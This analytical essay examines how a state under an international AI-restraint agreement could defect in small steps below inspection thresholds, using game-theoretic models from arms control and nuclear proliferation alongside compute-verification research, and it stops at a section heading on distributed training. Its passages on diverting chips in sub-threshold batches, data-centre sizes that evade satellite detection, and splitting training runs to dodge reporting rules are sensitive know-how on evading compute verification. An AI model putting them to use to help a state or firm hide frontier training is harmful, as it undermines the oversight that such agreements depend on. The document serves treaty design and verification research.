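# Incremental defection below detection thresholds in AI restraint agreements

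## How small steps can defeat a bargain over AI restraint

In a *restraint agreement*, a state limits or forgoes developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. Some governments might sign one out of fear of the technology. Others would want something in return, such as a security guarantee or access to computing power for permitted uses. The *inducement regime* is the part of the agreement that grants those benefits on condition of compliance and sets out when they shrink or stop. The *provider* is the state or group of states that supplies the benefits, and the *recipient* is the state that accepts limits in return. *Revocation* means that the provider withdraws some or all of the benefits in response to a breach.

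Revoking the benefits may end the agreement altogether, so no provider will want to do it over a trivial breach or a doubtful measurement. A recipient that wants both the benefits and the technology can exploit this reluctance. *Incremental defection* is a series of breaches or near-breaches, each too small or too ambiguous to bring revocation, that together give the recipient the technology the agreement is meant to deny it.

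Few people have written about this problem for AI. Work on AI agreements has mostly dealt with how to catch violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), for example, surveys the methods at length but leaves benefit sharing and enforcement out of scope. Much of the thinking about small steps therefore has to come from older fields, chiefly nuclear inspection, arms control and game theory.

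### What has been proposed, and where diplomacy stands

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, gives the full text of a possible treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans very large training runs, monitors medium-sized ones and tracks AI chips. Nobody could hold more than a small cluster of AI chips outside monitored facilities. To bring in reluctant countries, the coalition would offer benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", with sanctions in reserve. The natural recipients of these benefits are third countries, while the United States and China would mainly give each other restraint and the means to check it.

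Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a looser bargain in which the US and China must each declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, with no limit on what either may build. Daley assumes that both sides want the warning, and acknowledges that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. An inducement regime tries to create that interest through incentives. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check.

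As of early December 2026, no agreement that trades AI restraint for benefits is publicly known to be in force. The United States and China, which would have to lead one, have so far mostly talked. After a summit in Beijing in May, Donald Trump told reporters that he and Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). When asked what kind of guardrails, he said standard ones. In September the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

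Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and Thorbecke (2026) dismissed the statement in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In the Chinese state news agency's account, Xi urged coordination against AI security risks and asked that AI stay under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The account mentions no limit on development and no mechanism. Trump also opposed global regulation that might stifle AI at the gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

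The most concrete result was an agreement between the leaders, reported by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This rule covers only use, so it would leave a state free to train whatever it liked. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said in the same interview that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had tightened Chinese access to AI chips that same week, including rented chips in overseas data centres. Chip licences are the sort of benefit a provider could offer in return for restraint, but Bessent did not link the two in his remarks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

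### Why the limits fall on compute

*Compute* is the processing that trains or runs an AI system. One common way to measure it is to count operations. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and the two are often confused.) Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a run needs permission or is illegal. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring at 10²².

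The second way is to count hardware. Data centres hold many kinds of AI chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

Running time links the number of chips to the size of a training run. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a real run achieves a third of that, 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored sites, would need about six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand would need five weeks, and ten thousand would need less than four days. These are rough figures, but they show why an inspector who knows how many chips are unmonitored also knows roughly how large a hidden run could be.

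Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart say only that the size of a training run is *sometimes* a proxy for risk, and better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations every year, which is why the draft treaty also restricts some research. The advantage of compute is that inspectors can observe the hardware. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas or people because few companies can make them. The data centres and power supplies that the chips need are, as Daley notes, visible physical infrastructure.

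Even so, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres, partly because of *distributed training*, in which a developer trains one model across several sites linked by ordinary networks. They mention groups of about 5,000 chips that could together carry out a large run, and they expect a state that cheats on a ban to train this way, so inspectors may have to watch quite small facilities.

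Drafters who limit compute start from a *danger line*, the amount they judge enough to produce the forbidden capability. Nobody knows exactly where it lies, and Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for setting their own thresholds low. The *cap*, the limit written into the agreement, therefore sits some way below the danger line. An agreement may also have an *inquiry line* below the cap, at which questions or inspections begin without any finding of breach.

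Verifiers also need to check what happens inside a monitored site. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and a verifier confirms as much of the register as possible. The data centre then argues that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. They call this argument non-trivial, and most of the methods behind it still needed years of development when they wrote. Some chip-hours will always remain unconfirmed, and a patient recipient would exploit them. It might physically remove a few chips, or leave them in place and practise *compute structuring*, which means splitting or relabelling a workload so that each part stays below a reporting threshold.

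### Salami tactics

The tactic of advancing by small steps is much older than AI. The phrase "salami tactics" is usually credited to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who described how his party had disposed of its rivals in the late 1940s by cutting them away slice by slice. The historian Norman Stone thought that one of Rákosi's opponents, Zoltán Pfeiffer, may have coined it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling attributed the tactic's invention to children. In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands, which puts no more of him in the water than before, and soon he is wading back and forth, no deeper on average. By the end his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Game theorists have since modeled when such steps benefit the side taking them.

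The parents in Schelling's example can see what the child is doing, but no single step seems worth a confrontation. A provider in an AI agreement can face the same problem, for instance when a recipient relabels a workload and offers a plausible excuse. The provider may also fail to detect a step because it is too small, a problem that stories about salami tactics leave out.

### The example used throughout

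A recipient promises to keep no AI chips outside monitored sites, and a provider gives it benefits in return. At the end of each quarter, inspectors work out how many chips the sites should hold by taking the previous count, adding recorded deliveries and subtracting chips recorded as scrapped or exported. They then check how many are there. The *unexplained balance* is the expected number minus the number found, measured here in H100-equivalents. A positive balance means that chips seem to be missing.

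The inspectors' figure is never exact because shipments arrive during a count, dead chips are sent for repair, and older models have to be converted into H100-equivalents. In the example, the standard error of each quarter's balance is 1,000 H100-equivalents. If nothing is missing, the balance will fall within 1,000 of zero in about two quarters out of three, and within 2,000 in about nineteen out of twenty. Unless stated otherwise, errors are independent from quarter to quarter.

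The 1,000 is an assumption, because no inspectorate of this kind exists whose performance could be measured. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, which should help, but the real uncertainty could be far larger if a recipient understated its stock at the start.

The danger line in the example is 10,000 H100-equivalents outside the sites, and the recipient has four years to reach it. By the same rough arithmetic as before, 10,000 H100s running for a hundred days would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, some thirty times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a run. A tenth of the chips would be enough to exceed their limit in the same time. The inspectors' task is therefore easier in the example than under a stricter ban, and a design that fails here would fail worse under such a ban.

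*Breakout* is an open or rapid move to the forbidden capability in one large step. In the example, a recipient that reached 10,000 at once would produce a balance of around 10,000, ten times the standard error and too large to mistake for a miscount. The worry is then whether the provider can respond before the training run finishes.

A single large hidden programme poses a different detection problem. If the recipient smuggles in 10,000 unrecorded chips, or makes them in an undeclared plant, the quarterly balance stays near zero because the records still match the chips at the monitored sites. Better counting at those sites would not help. The provider would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers or chipmakers' records, and if it found the programme, there would be little doubt about what it had found.

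In incremental defection, the recipient removes the chips from the declared stock slowly. Over sixteen quarters it needs to remove only 625 a quarter, which is well under one standard error. A recipient that had removed nothing would still show a balance of 625 or more in over 25% of quarters, by chance. Any one reading is close to useless as evidence of cheating, and the recipient can truthfully say so each time.

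The recipient will plead honest error, and sometimes it will be right. Arms controllers faced the same difficulty in early 1963. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical findings. The treaty that the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

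An AI provider must make a similar judgement when it sets a *tolerance band*, the range of measured excess that the parties treat as error or accident and do not penalise. A narrow band raises the *false alarm rate*, the chance that a compliant recipient is flagged in a given quarter or over the whole agreement. If the band in the example ended at 1,000, a compliant recipient would exceed it about once every six quarters, and the agreement would soon collapse if the provider cut benefits each time.

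Random honest errors go in both directions and tend to cancel over many quarters, while 625 missing chips a quarter add up. This is the case for a *cumulative account*, a running total of unexplained balances over many periods, on which penalties can depend. It works less well against *systematic error*, a measurement bias that repeats every period and so does not average out. If a fault in the conversion tables made inspectors overestimate the expected stock by 625 chips every quarter, after four years they would find 10,000 chips missing, just as if the recipient had stolen them.

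## Working out when small steps pay

One more step is worthwhile for a recipient when its value exceeds the expected loss from revocation. That loss is the chance that the step brings revocation, multiplied by the value of the benefits still to come.

Suppose the remaining benefits are worth 100 to the recipient, and hiding 10,000 H100-equivalents from inspectors would be worth 64. If the recipient hid all the chips at once, the provider would almost certainly revoke the benefits, and the recipient would lose 100 to gain 64. If the recipient instead hid them in sixteen steps of 625 chips, each step would gain 4, which outweighs the expected loss as long as the chance of revocation is below 4%. At 3% a step, the recipient has a 61% chance of hiding all the chips without losing the benefits.

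The equal split leaves out how the temptation grows. A few hundred hidden chips are nearly useless alone, and most of the value comes when the stock reaches the danger line. By the last step, the recipient runs a 3% risk to finish something worth 64. The benefits at stake have also shrunk by then, because the agreement is close to its end. A threat that deters the first step may therefore fail to deter the fifteenth.

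### The provider's side

The provider compares the harm of a step with what it would lose by revoking, which can be a lot. It would give up whatever restraint the recipient was still showing, its inspectors would probably lose access, and its companies would lose business. This example sets the loss from revoking at 30 and the harm of each step at 5.

A provider that judges each step alone never revokes, because the step's harm of 5 is less than the 30 it would lose by revoking. When the next step comes, the earlier harm is already done, so the provider compares 5 with 30 again. After sixteen steps it has lost 80, and revoking has never looked like the better choice.

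A provider that looks ahead counts all the steps that revocation would prevent. Revocation costs it 30, the same as six steps, so it revokes at the first step if it expects more than six in all. If it expects sixteen, revoking at once saves 80. The saving shrinks as the provider waits. At the tenth step, seven remain, counting that one, and revocation saves 35. At the eleventh it saves 30, which only covers its cost. In the running example, the provider has until about halfway through the third year to decide, and a recipient that knows this only has to keep the argument going until then.

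These calculations assume that each step does equal harm and that revocation stops the remaining steps. If all the harm came when the recipient reached the danger line, revocation would be worthwhile right up to the last step. The provider could then wait, as long as it knew how close the recipient was to the line.

### Maass's model of salami tactics

*Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) models the same choice for states that expand their territory or influence. The basic move is a *fait accompli*, in which a state changes the situation without its rival's consent. The state gains *i* at a cost *c*, and expects further gains *y* if it succeeds. The rival can accept the change, losing *i* and expecting further losses *x*, or retaliate at a cost *r*, which inflicts a punishment *u* on the state and reverses the change with probability *v*.

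The rival accepts if *r* > *v*(*i* + *x*). A state that is sure of acceptance goes ahead if *i* + *y* > *c*. A state that is sure of retaliation may still go ahead if (1 − *v*)(*i* + *y*) > *c* + *u*. Maass explains Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 this way. Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions but valued the peninsula more, and he had little reason to fear that anyone would take it back.

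The provider's dilemma above is a case of the rival's inequality, with *r* at 30, *i* at 5 and *v* at 1. A provider that sets *x* at zero accepts every step. If revocation has only an even chance of stopping the programme, the provider needs to expect more than twelve steps, not six, before it acts. If revocation has no chance of stopping it, the provider accepts whatever happens, because the punishment *u* hurts the recipient but brings the provider nothing. In this model, a provider has no reason to withdraw benefits unless their loss slows the recipient's project. Losing access to computing power is more likely to do that than losing a trade concession. Reputation could be another reason to withdraw benefits, but Maass's equations don't include it.

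Maass uses the inequalities to derive five conditions that make salami tactics attractive: the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, reversal is unlikely, the state loses little by taking each step, the rival fears little further loss, and the state expects further gains. Maass illustrates them with the US annexation of Florida in the 1810s and Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. Maass chose both cases because they fit the model closely, so they show how it works but are a weak test of it. Nobody has applied the conditions to an AI agreement, and some of them depend on features of territory.

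Retaliation is risky for an AI provider too, but less so than for Spain, which could not fight for Florida without endangering the rest of its empire. The provider mostly risks harm to its trade, diplomacy and access. Maass advises defenders to prepare less risky, non-military responses, and a provider could do so by arranging to withdraw benefits in parts.

AI differs from land most in how easily a step can be reversed. Inspectors can count diverted chips and the recipient can surrender them, but it cannot surrender what its researchers learned by training models on them. It can also copy a model's weights, the numbers that store the results of training, before giving up the chips. The provider's chance of reversing a step is therefore high while the hidden chips sit idle and falls sharply once they have finished a useful run. A small unauthorised experiment that teaches the recipient a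 better training method may be harder to undo than the diversion of a thousand chips.

Steps that take few resources are at least as easy to find as they were in Florida, where President James Madison began by sending a single agent to encourage rebellion in the west. Diverting 625 chips might take a few people and some false paperwork. Expansionist states also limit the risk of a strong response by choosing places their rivals care little about. A recipient diverting chips can't do the same, because every diverted chip brings it closer to the one capability the provider most wants to deny it. A provider should therefore react sooner than a government defending a distant borderland.

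The rival's low fear of further loss is the condition that carries over best to AI agreements. A state can try to keep that fear low by blaming others for its gains. Madison blamed the intrusions into Florida on private adventurers. Putin attributed the seizure of Crimea to local self-defence groups and later admitted that Russian servicemen had backed them. A recipient could blame a careless clerk or a company acting without permission. It may not need to blame anyone, since counting errors already give it an excuse.

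The expectation of further gains matters more for chips than for land. Baton Rouge was worth having even if the United States never got Mobile, but 625 chips are of little use unless more follow. A recipient that deliberately takes the first batch therefore almost certainly plans to take others. Maass points out that even an unsuccessful step can show a state how its rival thinks. Similarly, a recipient that has to explain a discrepancy learns what the inspectors noticed.

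In Maass's model, the rival always knows that a step has happened. An AI provider often would not know, and the closest models of that problem come from work on nuclear weapons.

### Watching a programme through poor intelligence

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, study a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme and can attack to stop it. Coe (2012), *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, includes an earlier version of the model in a chapter written with Bas. In each period, the observer either attacks or offers the rival a share of what they are disputing. The rival then decides whether to work on the bomb. To build it, the rival must clear two technical hurdles, each of which it has some chance of clearing per period. Once the rival has the bomb, the observer must concede more. The observer sometimes learns which stage the rival has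 reached, but otherwise gets no information about its progress.

Bas and Coe prove in an online appendix that, without a deal, the rival always works on the bomb, because the observer does not reward it for holding back. If stopping a programme on its last hurdle would be worth a war, the observer waits, then attacks when it learns that the rival has cleared the first hurdle or when it has gone too long without news. Some of these wars are mistaken because the rival had not yet cleared the first hurdle. In other cases the rival gets the bomb before the observer expects it to.

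The observer's suspicion climbs towards certainty as the silence goes on only if the first hurdle is at least as easy as the second. If the second is easier, suspicion levels off, because a rival that had cleared the first would probably have finished by now. If the rival has a 30% chance per period of clearing the first hurdle and a 50% chance of clearing the second, the observer's belief that the rival has reached the second stage never exceeds 43% under Coe's formula, however long the observer waits. In that case, an observer that needs better than even odds before it acts will wait until it receives hard evidence or the bomb appears.

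The historical record is consistent with states waiting until a nuclear programme nears success before acting. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 cases. Outside wartime, states launched preventive attacks in only about 6% of cases where estimates put the programme less than four years from success, and in 1.9% where it was further off. They seriously considered attacking more than fourteen times as often in the first group. Revocation is far less drastic than bombing, so the 6% rate is a poor guide to how often an AI provider would revoke.

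When there is no deal, better intelligence does not always help in this model. An observer that expects to hear about progress in time is willing to wait longer, and sometimes it waits too long. In Coe's simulations, a small improvement to poor intelligence could raise the chance that the rival got the bomb. Under a deal, better monitoring makes cheating easier to punish, and Coe finds that it always helps.

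### When a deal holds

Coe's chapter also covers deals in which the rival agrees not to build the bomb in return for concessions. If the observer knows that the rival has already reached the last stage, such a deal holds under two conditions. The observer must prefer war to tolerating the programme, because otherwise its threat of war is not credible. The rival's expected loss from being caught must also be at least as large as its expected gain from success.

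Slow progress weakens the first condition. Suppose an observer has a 90% chance of winning a war, but only 70% if its rival has the bomb. Each side would lose 5% of the value in dispute by fighting, and the observer values each period at 95% of the one before. By Coe's formula, it would fight to stop a last-stage programme with a 20% chance of success per period but tolerate one with a 5% chance. The break-even point is about 8%. Bas and Coe assume that this chance depends on the rival's technical ability, and that a state either pursues the bomb or does not, with no partial effort. A recipient that could choose its own pace would have a reason to go slowly, because below some speed the provider would no longer want to carry out its threat.

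The second condition depends on detection. With the same numbers, a deal on a programme with a 20% chance of success per period holds if the observer catches cheating at least 25% of the time. For a programme half as fast, 11% is enough. Going slowly therefore makes this condition harder to meet only if the cheat's chance of being caught falls faster than its speed. Coe assumes that the observer catches cheating more than half the time in any period, which is generous when each shortfall is smaller than the usual counting error.

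A party that cheats can also stop. In Coe's model of deals made at an early stage, a rival that has cheated without success can return to compliance if the observer hasn't noticed. A recipient could similarly take a step, wait to see whether inspectors react, and continue only if they don't.

Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give peace a (second) chance*, conclude that states can make such a deal only if damaging conflict would follow without one, because the benefits of avoiding that conflict make the concessions worthwhile. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal relies on the threat of immediate conflict, where an early deal might rely on sanctions, but it must also be more generous. A state that expects the generous late offer will refuse the early one and keep working. Bas and Coe found support for these predictions in the history of nuclear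 deal-making.

For an AI agreement, this suggests a second motive for creeping forward. A recipient that never intends to build the forbidden system may still want to look close enough to it that the provider offers better terms. Each time a provider responds to a discrepancy by improving its offer, it makes the next discrepancy more attractive. Coe suggests that one reason a provider might hold firm is that it deals with other states, which will draw conclusions about their own agreements. A coalition with several recipients has that reason from the start, but a provider with only one has less to gain from making an example of it.

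### Models of AI agreements

Formal work on AI agreements has grown quickly since 2025, but it deals with large defections. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solves a game in which a leading country and a follower both pause frontier development, and each can secretly resume. Monitoring, which both pay for, produces true findings at a steady average rate, and a country that receives one in time can restart its own programme. In Gan's main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Given twelve months in which to respond, a country deters its rival if it has about a 32% chance of catching a breakout. A breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, but the risk of an open race makes its expected value no higher than that of complying. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and did not base them on data.

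The time available to respond also shrinks. Compute keeps growing while both countries comply, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. In Gan's calibration, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years in. Voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation unsustainable from the start. A provider may therefore find the same amount of missing compute tolerable in the first year and dangerous in the third.

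In Gan's model, countries make one decision per review period, and a country that resumes development stays committed to it. The model has no small steps or false findings, but it can be extended to give a rough idea of what slowing down would do. A programme at a quarter of the speed takes about four times as long, ignoring the growth of compute, which gives inspectors four times as long to find it. If the monthly rate of findings also falls to a quarter, the chance of detection stays at 32%. If it falls to a sixteenth, the chance drops to about 9%. Random counting errors bring the rate closer to the second case, because the evidence in each count grows with the square of the number of chips missing. As in Coe's model of deals, going slowly is worthwhile when the rate of detection falls by a larger proportion than the speed.

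Other recent work is less formal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model in which the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. Strong verification makes agreements more stable in this model because the other side can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects a defection. Small, ambiguous steps remove much of that advantage because they give the other side nothing clear to respond to. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses signatories' incentives qualitatively and omits a formal model for simplicity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes a shortage of concrete proposals for enforcing AI agreements and offers severe economic sanctions as a baseline.

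*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic. It treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it believes the others are restraining themselves too. If that is right and states act rationally, a treaty would probably need little enforcement. The trust dilemma may describe a government that fears superintelligence for its own sake, but it describes a recipient in an inducement regime less well, because a state that asks for payment presumably wants the technology more than it fears it. A recipient that doesn't want superintelligence may also creep if it thinks it can stop at a useful system somewhere beyond the cap.

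### Do repeated steps give the recipient away?

Repeated steps could also defeat the tactic by giving the provider information about the recipient. Maass warns expansionist states that the more frequent and brazen their moves, the more likely a rival is to see unlimited ambitions and decide to resist. After the 2008 war in Georgia, the United States sent aid and flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq but did little else to retaliate. Six years later, when Russia's annexation of Crimea made a pattern visible, the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions. Russia's prime minister estimated their cost at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea. Annexation was also more flagrant than the earlier intervention, so repetition explains only part of the stronger response.

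The objection is right in principle. Suppose the provider thinks the recipient is either honest or planning all sixteen steps, with a total harm of 80. At the start, revoking at a loss of 30 makes sense if the provider puts the chance of cheating above 37.5%. Each missing batch raises that chance, so even a provider that starts out trusting should eventually revoke.

How long this takes depends on how ambiguous the evidence is. Suppose the provider starts by putting a 10% probability on cheating and updates it after each quarterly count, knowing that a cheat would take 625 chips a quarter and that the standard error is 1,000. If the recipient is cheating and the readings are typical, that probability reaches about 35% after two years. By then only eight steps remain, worth 40, and the provider would need to be 75% sure before revoking. On typical readings it never becomes sure enough to revoke,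 and after all sixteen quarters it is still only about 72% sure. These figures assume no systematic error. If the provider also doubts its own conversion tables, a steady shortfall is even weaker evidence of intent.

The objection is stronger when a step leaves evidence that could not be accidental, such as forged serial numbers or an undeclared room full of chips. A single batch is nearly worthless alone, so proof that the recipient took one deliberately is good evidence that it planned to take more, and the provider can skip most of the waiting. A careful recipient will therefore choose steps that look like counting errors, even if bolder steps would be faster.

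*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models of military signalling to study how a state on the verge of a decisive AI advantage could convince a rival that it would not abuse that advantage. In its games, the state accepts losses in different ways and at different times, for example by giving something up at the outset or by making a commitment that it would suffer for breaking later. An honest recipient with an unexplained shortfall of chips could similarly try to clear itself by offering extra inspections, on the reasoning that they would be worse for a cheat than for an honest state. But a cheat that expects the inspectors to find nothing would make the same offer, so the offer is evidence of honesty only if the extra inspections have a fair chance of finding the missing chips.

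## Listing the small steps an AI limit leaves open

In the running example, the recipient removes chips from monitored sites a few hundred at a time, so inspectors could notice the loss by counting chips. Other steps leave every declared chip in place. A recipient can split one large training run into jobs that each look small, train across many sites that are too small to register, train on hardware approved for running models, or find algorithms that need less compute for the same result.

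Companies that are hiding nothing also do all of this for ordinary reasons. To distinguish them from companies that are defecting, a provider has to know which quantity changes at each step and who can see it change.

### Slow accumulation of chips

The stock of H100-equivalents outside monitored sites grows when a recipient diverts declared chips, buys new ones through middlemen, or never declares some of them. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state that expects limits may stockpile chips before anyone signs, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into military data centres. An agreement could therefore start with a hidden stock.

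Outsiders can trace most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these too, leaving something like a million unaccounted for, which is still a hundred times the danger line in the example. Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings, although it had looked only for large buildings.

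Much of the gap probably has innocent explanations. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which measures capacity in H100-equivalents and relies largely on chipmakers' sales. A chipmaker records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may not be running until weeks or months later. Some data centres have several owners, and many smaller buyers are grouped under "Other". A recipient could offer the same explanations for gaps in its own records.

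The best-documented case of accumulation is the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute, and the danger line in the example is 1.5% of that estimate. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling gets detected. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80%, and bases its central guess of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

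It is less clear how much of this moved in small lots. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, an average of roughly ten chips each at $25,000 a chip. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. But two very large alleged schemes account for nearly 90% of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of known diversions. Either small lots matter less than the stories about them suggest, or investigators mostly catch the large schemes.

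Chipmakers and customs officers are the most likely to notice chip smuggling. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers that the shippers had declared as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). That one seizure was worth about as much as all fifty of the C4ADS shipments. Statisticians can also spot smuggling that border officers miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The mismatch is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it appears only when someone compares the two countries' records. An agreement could make that comparison routine by having exporters and importers report separately.

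Growth in chip sales makes inspection harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months. If inspectors lose track of a constant share of deliveries, the computing power they miss each quarter doubles at the same rate.

Finding unrecorded chips means finding the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, the power draw of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection weakens sharply below that size. A large site is recognisable by its cooling plant, which is far too big for an ordinary building of the same floor area. A site a tenth as large needs only the sort of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller, because a growing number of ordinary businesses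 draw a similar load.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open-source study, whose classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In the running example, satellites would begin to detect a single hidden site at about the time the recipient already had what it wanted.

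Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about new chips, because so few companies can make them. If inspectors followed every chip from the factory to a monitored site, the search for hidden stock would matter mainly at the start of the agreement. Diversion from the declared sites would still be possible, and the provider relies on the quarterly count to detect it.

### Compute structuring

Structuring splits a training run into pieces so that less compute is recorded against each job or customer, while the number of chips stays the same. The name comes from finance, where people break up large transactions to stay under the amount that a bank must report. The pieces can run one after another or at the same time, perhaps with different cloud companies. Developers also have good reasons to work in pieces, because they restart long runs after faults, try out many small models, and rent capacity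 wherever it is available. Cloud companies see the jobs they run, but there may be no single company that sees them all.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to reconnect the pieces of a divided training run, starting with a rough classification of every job. The cloud company asks what the job is for and classifies it as training if the customer says so. Otherwise, the company compares the job's total operations, operations per second, and speed of connections between machines with set thresholds. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, one that reaches none does not, and anything in between is "potentially training". The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal limit, or it would miss the pieces. For a reporting rule at 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴.

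Next, the method examines every period in which a customer ran jobs that might be training, and adds up the operations in jobs that ran one after another. The customer is due for inspection if the total reaches the legal limit, or if the average rate is high enough to finish a frontier model within three or four years. The method then does the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and finally for mixtures of sequential and parallel jobs. For example, under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, four consecutive jobs of 3 × 10²⁵ would each pass, but their total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would flag the customer for inspection.

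Seferis and Fist also consider customers who disguise training as something else. They argue that a disguise can only add activity to the training job, which still needs enough compute, speed and bandwidth to reach the thresholds.

The method depends on five assumptions. First, fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. Second, these companies can record the measurements without reading customers' code or data, and most already collect them. Third, they know who their customers are. Fourth, they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, which happens only in part today and which Seferis and Fist see as mainly a political problem. Fifth, developers are in a hurry. Seferis and Fist count the method as a success if evasion stretches a training run to three years or more, because the rest of the field will have advanced by then.

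A restraint agreement undermines the assumption that the field will move on during a slow training run. If the agreement works, a model that took three years to train in secret may still be ahead of everyone else's when it is finished. Catching such a run would require a much lower rate threshold, which would also flag a larger number of honest customers.

The records' usefulness also depends on whose cloud companies keep them. Seferis and Fist have in mind a private developer evading a regulator. If the recipient's own government is cheating, the records come from companies it controls. They are much more useful when the benefit is access to computing power in the provider's data centres, because the provider's companies then hold the records.

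The method would still flag some honest customers, because it adds up consecutive jobs without checking whether one continued the last. A company that trained four unrelated models would look the same as one that trained a single model in four parts. Seferis and Fist accept this because only a few companies can afford frontier training and an unnecessary inspection is a small burden. A mistaken flag would do more harm if it put a country's benefits at risk, so in an inducement regime a flag should only open an inquiry.

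Seferis and Fist concede that the method would miss a run split into parts that train almost independently, because it links parallel jobs by the data that passes between them. When they wrote, developers had cut this traffic about 500-fold, but only for small models on four groups of eight chips. They expect that at frontier scale even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be large and regular enough to notice. If they are wrong, they say, checks built into the chips may become necessary. They argue for the method but do not test it on real cloud records.

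### Distributed training

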